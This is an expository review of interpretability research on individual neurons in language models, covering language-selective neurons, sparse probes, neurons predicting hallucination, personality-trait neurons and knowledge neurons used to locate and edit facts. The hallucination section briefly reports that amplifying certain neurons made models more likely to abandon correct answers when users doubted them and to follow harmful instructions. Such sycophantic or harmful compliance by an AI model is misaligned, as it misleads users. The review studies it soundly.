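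### Selecting neurons by how unevenly they fire

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, looked for neurons that fire more often on one language than on others. They worked mainly with Meta's LLaMA-2, whose largest version has 2.29 million neurons, and with BLOOM, a model trained on many languages. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language through a model and counted how often each neuron fired. They treated a gated neuron as firing when its gate's output was above zero.

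Let $p_j^k$ be the share of tokens in language $k$ on which neuron $j$ fires. Tang and colleagues rescale these shares so that they add up to 1 across languages, then compute their entropy:

$$q_j^k = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_m p_j^m}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k q_j^k \log q_j^k .$$

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low when a neuron's firing is concentrated in one or two languages. If a neuron fires on 60% of French tokens and 6% of English ones, these rates become 0.91 and 0.09 when rescaled to sum to 1, and their entropy is 0.30. A neuron that fires on 60% of tokens in both languages has an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible value for two languages.

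A neuron that fires on 1% of French tokens and 0.1% of English ones also gets 0.30, because the rescaling discards how often it fires overall. Tang and colleagues therefore take the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and keep only those whose firing rate in at least one language is above the 95th percentile of all firing rates. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, this means firing on more than 51.5% of that language's tokens. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* warns that the results depend heavily on such thresholds.

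In that model the method found about 23,000 neurons. Six of the seven languages had between 5,000 and 6,200 each, with some neurons shared between languages, but English had only 836. The neurons are concentrated in the first and last few layers. The second layer has about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four layers have over 1,000 each. Tang and colleagues suggest that the early layers convert each language into a shared representation and the late layers convert it back into words.

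### Switching the language neurons off

Tang and colleagues then set each language's neurons to zero and measured perplexity in all the languages. Perplexity rose mostly in the language whose neurons they had set to zero. They also had the largest LLaMA-2 model answer open-ended questions in several languages, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers | Japanese answers |
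|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Removing random neurons made little difference, so the selected ones clearly matter for generating text. But "language-specific" is too strong a name for some of them, because removing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62 points, almost as much as removing the French neurons did (1.69). Chinese and Japanese share about a quarter of their neurons, probably because the languages share many written characters.

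Raising the neurons' activations can also change which language the model writes in. LLaMA-2 often answers in English when asked a question in another language. When the researchers set a language's neurons to their average activation for that language, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 60% to 97% for Vietnamese. The grades GPT-4 gave the answers changed much less, rising by 0.05 to 0.51 points in five languages and falling slightly in Vietnamese.

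The neurons therefore seem to influence which language a model uses more than how well it uses that language. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) supports this. It tested whether changing such neurons in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo would improve reasoning and reading comprehension in languages with little training data. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point overall.

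### Script, English and the choice of test

A neuron that fires on Hindi might respond to the language or only to its usual script, Devanagari. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by converting the same sentences into Latin letters and running the entropy method again. The paper tested Llama and Gemma models with one to nine billion parameters.

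The neurons for a language in its own script overlapped little with those for the same language in Latin letters. The overlap, meaning the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was typically below 0.3. The researchers call the sets nearly disjoint, which is slightly exaggerated at the upper end, since two equally large sets with an overlap of 0.3 share 46% of their members. The neurons for the Latin-letter versions also hardly overlapped with the English neurons. Shuffling the words of each sentence left many sets largely intact, and the overlap between the original and shuffled sets was often above 0.7 for languages with a distinctive script. The neurons thus mostly track characters and common words and depend little on grammar.

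This doesn't conflict with the ablation results, because a model needs Devanagari characters to write ordinary Hindi. But a monitor that used the "Hindi neurons" to detect Hindi would miss much of the Hindi that people type in Latin letters.

The small number of English neurons may partly reflect the selection rule. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the entropy depends only on how often a neuron fires, not on how strongly. If a neuron's gate output is always positive, but around 1 in French and around 5 in English, its firing rate is 100% in both languages and its entropy is at the maximum, so the method doesn't select it. The method also treats every negative value as inactive. The gate's Swish function can go down to about −0.28, so the method misses a neuron whose gate output is near −0.2 for English and near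 zero for other languages.

The study instead compares the full distributions of a neuron's gate values in each pair of languages. If $f_k$ and $f_m$ are the distributions in languages $k$ and $m$, their overlap is

$$S(k,m) = \int \min\big(f_k(v),\, f_m(v)\big)\,dv,$$

which is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't meet. The method splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least, and selects the neuron if even the closest pair across the split overlaps very little. The smaller group is the neuron's language or languages.

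To test the selection in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average over the other languages. Averaged across the seven languages, this did about five times as much damage to the target language per neuron when the neurons were chosen by overlap rather than by entropy. For English, replacing the neurons chosen by entropy did no measurable damage, while replacing those chosen by overlap raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47 nats, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to less than a quarter of its original value. Replacing the neurons assigned to Chinese alone did almost nothing, but replacing those assigned jointly to Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 nats on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese.

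Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, found a larger failure of the entropy method. They zeroed the neurons it selected in the smallest LLaMA-2 model and ran a multiple-choice test in each language. They compared the results with those of a method that traces the model's output score backward through the network, assigns each neuron a share of it, and picks neurons whose shares are unusually concentrated for one language. The table shows accuracy on each test after they zeroed the neurons selected for that test's language.

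| Test | No change | Entropy neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons chosen by output share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (MMLU) | 45.8% | 45.8% | 42.5% | 34.8% |
| Chinese (C-Eval) | 34.7% | 34.1% | 31.7% | 33.1% |
| Vietnamese (Belebele) | 37.2% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 22.3% |

The entropy neurons mattered less than random ones in every language. A random neuron is more likely to do something that every task needs, whereas many language neurons sit near the output, where they help choose words. A multiple-choice answer is only a letter, so it may not depend on those neurons. This would reconcile Le and Li's result with the perplexity rises that Tang and colleagues measured, but it isn't the whole explanation, because the entropy neurons also had little effect on the open-ended answers that Le and Li graded. The small model's answers were so poor to begin with, averaging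 about 2 out of 10 in Chinese and Vietnamese, that they had little room to get worse.

Neurons chosen by their share of the output were not specific to one language either. Removing the neurons selected for Vietnamese also cut the English score from 45.8% to 35.2%. All three tests have four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, and the Chinese score was less than ten points above that before any neurons were removed.

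### Probes with few neurons, and the French neuron

An ordinary probe reads a whole layer, and it can reach its maximum accuracy early, as it did for the Python constructs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited their probes to $k$ neurons and varied $k$ from 256 down to 1. They tested the probes on more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The probe with $k=1$ identifies the single neuron that best predicts a property.

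Choosing the neurons is the difficult step, because a layer of the smallest model has 2,048 neurons and even $k=3$ allows 1.4 billion combinations. The researchers first kept the neurons with the largest difference of means. They then trained a probe on those neurons, dropped the ones with the smallest weights, and repeated this until only $k$ were left. For small $k$, they also used an exact optimization method that can prove no better set exists among the candidates. They measured every probe's F1 score on new text.

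*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* averaged each neuron's activation over a passage from the European Parliament's proceedings and trained a probe to identify the passage's language from these averages. One neuron separated French from the other languages almost perfectly. Recording its activation token by token ruled out that it fired only on, say, French nouns. It also fired on French names and words closely tied to France in text in other languages.

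In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting one French-selective neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and hardly affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, the same intervention raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%. The larger model probably has other neurons that also indicate that text is French, although the experiment does not show this directly.

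Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues also asked whether larger models need fewer neurons to represent a property. On average they do, but the pattern varied by property. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew, while parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some simple properties, such as whether a word is in capitals, may become harder to read from one neuron. A larger model can have separate neurons for capitals used in abbreviations, in Python constants and for shouting online.

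Two of their cases show how a sparse probe can mislead. For "social security" and 20 other compound words, they found single neurons that separated the compound almost perfectly from other uses of its words. But on 300 million tokens of general text, one of these neurons also fired on a wide variety of unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three such neurons still singled out "social security" almost perfectly, because the unrelated phrases differed from neuron to neuron. This is direct evidence of superposition in a language model. In the other case, a neuron for the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score above 0.95 on the probe's data, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which were too rare in the probe's data to affect the score much.

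### Neurons associated with hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were true. Gao, Chen and colleagues (*H-Neurons*, 2025) used a sparse probe to find neurons that predict hallucination. They asked six models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly, excluding refusals. GPT-4o marked the tokens in each response that contained the answer.

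For each neuron they measured its share of the MLP block's output. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and output weights $v_j$, then

$$c_j = \frac{\lVert a_j v_j \rVert}{\lVert \sum_i a_i v_i \rVert}.$$

They averaged this over the answer tokens, and separately over the other tokens. They then trained a classifier to distinguish answer tokens in false answers from tokens in true answers or filler words. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values pushed most weights to exactly zero. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-neurons". The measure ignores the sign of the activation, so it doesn't distinguish a strongly positive gated neuron from a strongly negative one.

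The selected neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of all neurons, and Llama-3.1-8B had about nine of them. The table compares classifiers built on these neurons with classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. It gives their average accuracy over the six models, on sets of half true and half false answers.

| Test questions | H-neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, same source as training | 78.8% | 62.4% |
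| Questions that people typed into a search engine | 68.8% | 57.2% |
| Biomedical questions | 71.4% | 58.3% |
| Questions about invented things | 80.9% | 62.3% |

The H-neurons beat the random ones in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where its nine neurons scored 43.1%, worse than guessing.

Gao, Chen and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activations by a factor between 0 and 3. They measured how often a model went along with a false premise, adopted false information from the prompt, gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, or followed a harmful instruction. All four generally became more common as the factor rose. The average increase was about 3.0 points per unit in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, so going from 0 to 3 raised these rates by about seven to nine points. The increase was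 not always steady, and in the smallest model the rate of giving in to the user's doubts rose at first and then fell.

The researchers conclude that the neurons carry a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one form of it. The scaling experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because its four tests measure compliance, not how often the model invents an answer to an ordinary question. The researchers also chose the strength of the sparsity penalty partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with the neurons suppressed, so good trivia performance after suppression is partly a result of that choice.

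They also tested whether the neurons originate before instruction tuning, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the models as they were before this tuning, and the classifiers still predicted false answers well above chance in all six. The neurons' weights also changed less than most during tuning. On a scale where 1 is the least changed neuron in the model and 0.5 is average, the H-neurons averaged 0.97 in Mistral-Small, but the figure for the Gemma and Llama models is given only as above 0.58. This is good evidence that the neurons' link with false answers arises in pretraining, but showing the same for their effect on compliance would require scaling the neurons in the untuned models.

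### Do the hallucination neurons generalize?

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained such classifiers in six domains (trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgment and software vulnerabilities) and tested each one on all six. Across five models, the average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 between domains. The drop is large, but the tasks differ in more than subject. Several ask the model to pick from fixed labels, for example to say whether a financial phrase is positive. In those tasks, a "hallucination" is just a wrong label, and a classifier might succeed by learning which label the model tends to get wrong. The original study tested only open questions with factual answers, so the two results are compatible.

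Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated a modified version of the original procedure on two versions of Gemma. The selected neurons still predicted hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia and 0.974 on biomedical questions in the general-purpose version. Suppressing them had a small effect. Setting the nine selected neurons to zero lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, and a similar test of the medical version lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Both drops are statistically significant, and the researchers report that suppressing random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce them.

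However, suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy in both cases, which should not happen if they caused false answers. One possible explanation is that the model refused more often, since the scoring counted refusals as wrong. But doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy, to 49.0% and 46.7%, so any disturbance of these neurons may slightly impair the model. Cavus and colleagues did not measure the model's general ability, which they name as the most important thing to check.

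Cavus and colleagues also found that the list of neurons is partly arbitrary. Of the 22 neurons selected across three sets of questions, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with some neuron that the probe had left out. To see why this matters, suppose two neurons have identical activations and the probe needs a total weight of 1. The penalty on the sum of weights is 1 whether one neuron gets all the weight or each gets half. If the neurons are only nearly identical, small accidents in the data determine which one the probe keeps. A penalty on the squared weights would be 1 for a single neuron and 0.5 for an even split, so it spreads the weight. When they refitted the probe with the squared penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons stayed in its top ranks.

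Resampling the training data also changed the list of selected neurons. The resulting sets had overlap scores of 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 means identical sets. Four neurons appeared in both the trivia and the biomedical lists, far more than chance would produce, but none appeared in all three lists. A probe of this kind can detect a signal without identifying the neurons that carry it.

### Personality neurons

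In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada studied the Big Five, the five traits that psychologists most often use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. They gave the model the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire and asked it to name the trait that each one measures. The neurons therefore concern the model's knowledge of personality traits, not a personality of its own.

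They first trained a probe at each layer to identify the trait, testing it each time on a statement left out of training. In all the models, accuracy rose steeply and was high by about a fifth of the way through the layers. They then ranked every neuron by how well it separated one trait's statements from those of the other 48. The most selective neurons in Llama-3-8B clustered in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19, and the sets for different traits overlapped less than random sets would.

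To switch the model from one trait to another, they took the top 30% of neurons for each trait. They set the target trait's neurons to the 99th percentile of their activations on that trait's statements, and the original trait's neurons to the 1st percentile of their activations on other statements. They counted how often the answer changed to the target trait and how often it changed to a third trait, which they call spillover.

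| What they changed | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% of neurons in layer 16 | A probe's reading of layer 16 | Over 80% success for some traits, with little spillover |
| Top 30% of neurons in the whole model | The trait that the model names | Up to about 50% success, varying by trait |
| Neurons in layer 16 only | The trait that the model names | Success close to zero |

Boosting the target trait's neurons had little effect on the probe's readings for other traits, whereas suppressing the original trait's neurons shifted the reading to other traits more or less at random. In the model's own answers, extraversion was the easiest trait to induce, and conscientiousness and open-mindedness were the hardest. Attempts to induce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced extraversion instead, perhaps because the extraversion neurons overlap more with those of the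 other traits.

The success with the probe is less surprising than it looks. The probe reads the residual stream at layer 16, to which that layer's neurons add directly. If the probe's weights for a trait are $w$ and the researchers change each activation by $\Delta a_j$, the trait's score changes by

$$\sum_j \Delta a_j\,(w \cdot v_j).$$

The neurons that respond to a trait are likely to write in the direction the probe associates with that trait. Changing thousands of them at once should then change the probe's output, even if no later layer uses that direction. The method also selects too many neurons to call them personality neurons, since 30% of Llama-3-8B's neurons is about 138,000. Harada and Hamada do not report a control that pushes an equally large random set of neurons to extreme values, which would show how much of the change in the answers comes from disruption alone.

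### Why a neuron can predict a trait without controlling it

This can happen in at least three ways. First, the neuron and the trait may have a common cause. Suppose a model wrongly answers 400 of 500 questions about obscure people and 100 of 500 about famous people. A neuron that fires only on obscure names would predict errors with 80% accuracy, about as well as the H-neurons do on trivia. Switching it off would not give the model any knowledge about obscure people. If obscurity explains the correlation, the neuron should stop predicting errors when the questions compared are equally obscure.

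Another possibility is that the neuron does affect the output, but other neurons carry the same signal, so removing it alone changes little. Removing all the correlated neurons together would test this. Cavus and colleagues proposed a related control, using neurons drawn from the correlated clusters, but have not run it.

Finally, a probe may be able to read information from the neuron that no later part of the model uses. To rule this out, researchers must find parts of the model that depend on the neuron. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, did this for a neuron that fires on German text. They found neurons in later layers that recognise and continue common German phrases, but only when the German neuron is active.

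The table shows which explanations the main studies rule out. If an ablation changes the output, the ablated neurons are not fully redundant and the model uses their activations, but a common cause is still possible.

| Study and neurons | Common cause | Full redundancy | Unused readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, language | Not ruled out, and script explains much of the selection | Ruled out for whole sets, when the model writes text | Ruled out for whole sets |
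| Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, French | Partly ruled out, since the neuron fires across French text and not on one kind of word | Ruled out in the smallest model, barely tested in the largest | Ruled out in the smallest model |
| Gao, Chen and colleagues, hallucination | Not ruled out | Ruled out for compliance, not for false answers | Ruled out for compliance, not for false answers |
| Harada and Hamada, personality | Not ruled out, since 60 statements may share wording as well as traits | Not tested, because they forced activations to extremes and did not remove neurons | Ruled out for the model-wide sets, not for layer 16 |

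An intervention with no effect, such as the one on layer 16 for personality, fits all three explanations. Later layers may not use the trait information in layer 16, or they may combine information from many layers, so that the others override the one that was changed. Changing the same number of neurons spread over several layers would help to distinguish these explanations, as would recording whether trait neurons in later layers respond when layer 16 changes. The same ambiguity affects claims that particular neurons store facts, an area where researchers have also tried to edit what the model knows.

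## Neurons said to store facts

BERT can complete "The capital of Ireland is ___" with "Dublin", so its weights must link the two. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues proposed that each fact depends largely on a handful of MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. They built on an earlier idea that an MLP block works like a lookup table, in which a neuron's input weights are the key and its output weights are the value. A neuron that stored Ireland's capital would respond to "Ireland" together with "capital" and push the output toward "Dublin".

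### Scoring a neuron by its effect on the answer

To find these neurons, Dai and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method for dividing the credit for a network's output among its parts. Let $P_j(v)$ be the probability of the correct answer when a researcher holds neuron $j$ at the value $v$ and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the neuron's ordinary activation at the blank is $a_j$, its score is

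$$\mathrm{Attr}_j = a_j \int_0^1 P_j'(\alpha a_j)\, d\alpha .$$

The gradient $P_j'$ is the rate at which the probability changes as the activation rises. The integral averages this rate over the path from zero to the ordinary activation. The researchers approximated the integral with 20 steps.

Suppose a neuron's activation at the blank is 2 and the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.6. As a researcher lowers the activation to zero, the probability stays at 0.6 until the activation reaches 1, then falls steadily to 0.2. The gradient is 0 when the activation is between 1 and 2, and 0.4 when it is between 0 and 1, so its average is 0.2 and the neuron's score is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. A researcher who checked only the gradient at the original activation of 2 would have found 0 and dismissed the neuron.

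The score equals the drop from 0.6 to 0.2, because integrating a function's gradient along a path gives the difference between the function's values at the two ends. As written, the formula gives the effect of setting one neuron to zero. But the actual calculation probably varied many neurons at once, since it took 13.3 seconds per fact, far too little time to vary each of BERT's 36,864 neurons separately. In that case the scores also reflect how neurons affect one another.

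Recording ranks neurons by their activation $a_j$ alone. A neuron with an activation of 6 on every prompt would rank first, but its integrated gradient is zero if turning it down doesn't affect the answer. Unlike recording, the integrated gradients method needs someone to specify the correct answer in advance.

### Paraphrases and the four neurons

Some high-scoring neurons respond to the wording of a prompt rather than to the fact. To remove them, Dai and colleagues wrote each fact in several ways, such as "X is a member of Y" and "X belongs to the organization of Y". For each prompt, they selected the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, then kept only those selected for most of the prompts. They did this for 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 wordings per relation. For comparison, they applied the same filter to the neurons with the highest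 activations.

| | Chosen by integrated gradients | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability when set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The neurons chosen by integrated gradients clearly had more influence. But the changes in probability are relative, so a 29% drop would take an answer from 0.60 to about 0.43, and "Dublin" could easily still be the model's first choice. The researchers also don't describe using separate prompts for this test, and the neurons' high scores already implied that removing them would lower the probability.

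The figure of about four neurons per fact is partly a result of the procedure. The researchers first required a neuron to appear for 70% of the prompts, then adjusted this cutoff for each relation until the average number of neurons fell between two and five. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* that with the cutoff fixed at 70%, the average in BERT ranged from 0.2 to 29 neurons, depending on the relation.

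### The first attempts to edit facts

Dai and colleagues also tried to replace BERT's answers with different ones. They edited the output weights of each fact's knowledge neurons by subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became BERT's first choice for 34.4% of the facts, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons.

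This is weaker evidence of storage than it looks. BERT scores candidate words largely by how well its final vector matches theirs, so writing a word's vector into any strongly active neuron near the output should make that word more likely, whatever the neuron did before. Random neurons are a poor control because many probably have activations close to zero at the blank. Neurons chosen for high activation would have been a better control.

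In a second experiment, the researchers tried to erase whole relations by setting the output weights of each relation's 20 most common knowledge neurons to zero. For places of birth, perplexity rose by 106.6% on prompts about that relation and by 1.1% on prompts about others. For places of work, the rises were 141.2% and 10.1%. The researchers present both experiments as a proof of concept.

### From influence to storage

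The paper usually says that the neurons "express" a fact, which is a careful choice of word, but its hypothesis is that MLP blocks store facts. An argument from "changing these neurons changes the answer" to "the fact is stored here" needs all of the following premises:

1. Changing the neurons changes the probability of the correct answer.
2. The effect is specific to that fact and does not come from disturbing something that many facts need.
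3. The same neurons matter however someone words the question.
4. The neurons' own weights supply the answer. They do not just strengthen an answer that earlier parts of the network have already supplied.
5. Nothing else in the model supplies the answer independently, so rewriting these weights rewrites the fact.

The suppression results support the claim that these neurons influence the model's output, but the evidence that each neuron's influence is specific to one fact is mixed. Facts with different relations share almost no neurons, but two facts with the same relation share an average of 1.23 of their about four neurons, so part of each set seems to be tied to the relation.

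Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on passages from the web. Average activation was 0.485 on passages that contained both the subject and the answer, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on passages that contained the subject, with a random word blanked out. But the blank in the first group always hides a particular kind of word, often a place name, so a neuron that responds whenever a blank calls for a place name would also activate more on that group. "The capital of France is ___" would have been a better control for a neuron that supposedly stores Ireland's capital.

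The hardest step is showing that the neurons supply the answer. In one model, a neuron in layer 10 might add "Dublin" when nothing reaching that layer points to it. In another, attention might bring "Dublin" to the blank before layer 10, where a neuron then strengthens whichever city is already most likely. Setting either neuron to zero could lower the probability of "Dublin" by the same amount, but only the first neuron stores anything about Ireland.

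*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) argues that some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small can affect factual answers without storing the facts. Eight neurons each ranked among the 20 highest-scoring for at least 16 of 20 factual prompts, although the answers included Paris, Jupiter and the chemical symbol for gold. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons mostly push toward common words such as "the" and "in".

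The rise of 8 points is unexpected, since a high positive score should mean that removing the neuron lowers the probability. It may have happened because the neurons interact strongly or because the ranking included large negative scores. The study also covers only one layer of one small model. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT, which reads text in both directions, store facts.

### Grammar gives the same kind of result

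Niu and colleagues tested whether the method would find knowledge neurons for something that isn't a fact. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and blanked out the word before the noun. In BERT, the method selected one neuron in layer 9 for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and for none with "this" or "that". Setting this neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several".

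The neuron didn't follow the grammar exactly. Suppressing it also made "scattered" less likely. That word is correct with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but appears more often with plural ones, and Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together. Although the probabilities changed, the model's choice between the right word and the wrong one changed in at most 5.2% of cases in any of the grammar tests.

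This result shows that a few influential neurons can be found for grammar as well as for facts. It does not refute storage, because a model could also store grammar. Niu and colleagues think that MLP neurons hold patterns of word use, which they don't consider knowledge.

They also tested whether an edit carries over to reversed and reworded versions of the same question. They used ROME, a 2022 method by Kevin Meng and colleagues that rewrites the output weights of one MLP layer to give a new answer to one question. It succeeded on the edited question in 96% to 100% of cases in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, but much less often on the reversed and reworded versions. After an edit changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL answered that the capital of Canada was Rome, but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit made it answer that people with a toothache should see a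 lawyer, it still answered that people with "tooth pain" should see a dentist.

How much this weakens the storage claim depends on what counts as a stored fact. A model might store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as two separate associations, in which case editing one would leave the other unchanged. The failure with "tooth pain" is stronger evidence against storage, because the question is the same and only the name of the complaint has changed.

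### Different wordings, different neurons

The paraphrase filter relies on the assumption that each fact has one set of neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Knowledge Localization* by finding neurons separately for each wording of a question, then calculating the fraction of distinct neurons that appeared for more than one wording. For example, if three wordings give neurons 1, 2 and 3, neurons 3 and 4, and neurons 5 and 6, only neuron 3 repeats, so the score is 1/6, or 0.17.

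In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts scored below the researchers' cutoff with all three localization methods, averaging about 0.03. The cutoff is a matter of choice, but even the facts above it, whose neurons were called "consistent", averaged only 0.16 to 0.19. This means that more than four in five of their neurons, on average, were identified for only one wording.

Chen and colleagues then tried to erase facts from Llama 3 8B by setting weights to zero. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

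| Facts | Neurons erased | Same wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Those for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Consistent | Those for all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | Those for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For the inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording hardly affected the other wordings. Erasing the neurons for every wording did affect them, but it also doubled the model's perplexity.

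Chen and colleagues still think that knowledge neurons exist, but propose that they are tied to the question rather than the fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. An editing method built on this idea outperformed two baselines at erasing facts, by 8% and 9%. Their proposal keeps the neurons but gives up most of the original claim, since a fact would then have a different location for each way of asking about it.

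### Editing works almost anywhere

If a fact has a location, that location should be the best place to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. It located each fact by causal tracing, which examines layers rather than single neurons. This method adds noise to the subject of the prompt, which usually makes the correct answer much less likely. It then restores the original output of a few neighboring MLP layers at one token and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. In one example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in the city of" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, their tracing effect would be about one half.

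They then edited each fact with ROME at several layers. Layer 6 is ROME's default because tracing effects are high in that region on average. But facts with larger tracing effects at layer 6 were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

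This is partly a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain, and the 94.7% figure probably reflects mainly the failures at the last layer. The researchers also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact. In these settings the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 points.

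This undermines the use of edits as evidence of where a fact is stored, including the edits in the original BERT study. If a researcher can overwrite a fact at layer 20 when tracing locates it at layer 5, a successful edit at layer 5 does not confirm that the model stores the fact there. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They conclude only that tracing and editing test different things, not that tracing is wrong.

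### The case for finer localization

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Precise Localization of Memories* that tracing whole layers is too coarse. They point out that ROME often attaches the new answer to the subject in general. For example, after an edit that moves the next Olympics from Tokyo to Los Angeles, the model may answer "Los Angeles" to other questions about the Olympics. Their method scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by how strongly its output weights favor the answer word, then trains new output weights for only the highest-scoring neurons.

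In GPT-J, this method produced the new answer 99.8% of the time. Editing with Dai and colleagues' neurons scored 18.1%, below the unedited model's 21.5%. On one measure of whether other questions kept their answers, this method scored 84.2% and ROME 37.4%, so choosing neurons carefully does lead to fewer unwanted changes. But the method picks neurons that write the old answer directly into the output, and retraining them can change the answer whether or not they were its source. The edited model also seldom gave the answers that logically follow from an edit, scoring 17.5% on these, against 14.8% for the unedited model.

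*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that single neurons matter for facts. The researchers looked for "entity cells", neurons tied to a person or place across many different questions. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers. For Barack Obama, the researchers found the same neuron for most misspellings and variants of the name.

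They then reversed the neuron's effect by multiplying its activation by numbers down to −3. The model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, on a scale where 1 is normal recall, while its recall of facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. The effect was similarly selective for 131 of the 200 neurons. They also replaced the name in a question with "X", set X's activations to the average across many entities, and switched on the entity's neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron.

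These are strong effects for one neuron, though the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which makes a good result more likely. Multiplying the activation by −3 is also a stronger intervention than ablation, because it makes the neuron push the model away from the entity. In the six other models, the effects were weaker or less consistent. An entity cell also responds to a subject rather than to a particular fact about it. Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as access points to facts spread over other parts of the network, so their results support the claim that the neurons influence the model's output but don't show that they store facts.

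### Where the question stands

Researchers still use integrated gradients to find influential neurons. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for example, uses the method to find neurons linked to knowledge about social bias, then strengthens them. Others have extended gradient scores to whole circuits. The neurons found with these methods are often not specific to facts. *GKnow* (2026) reports that the 100 top-scoring neurons for factual gender overlap heavily with those for gender stereotypes.

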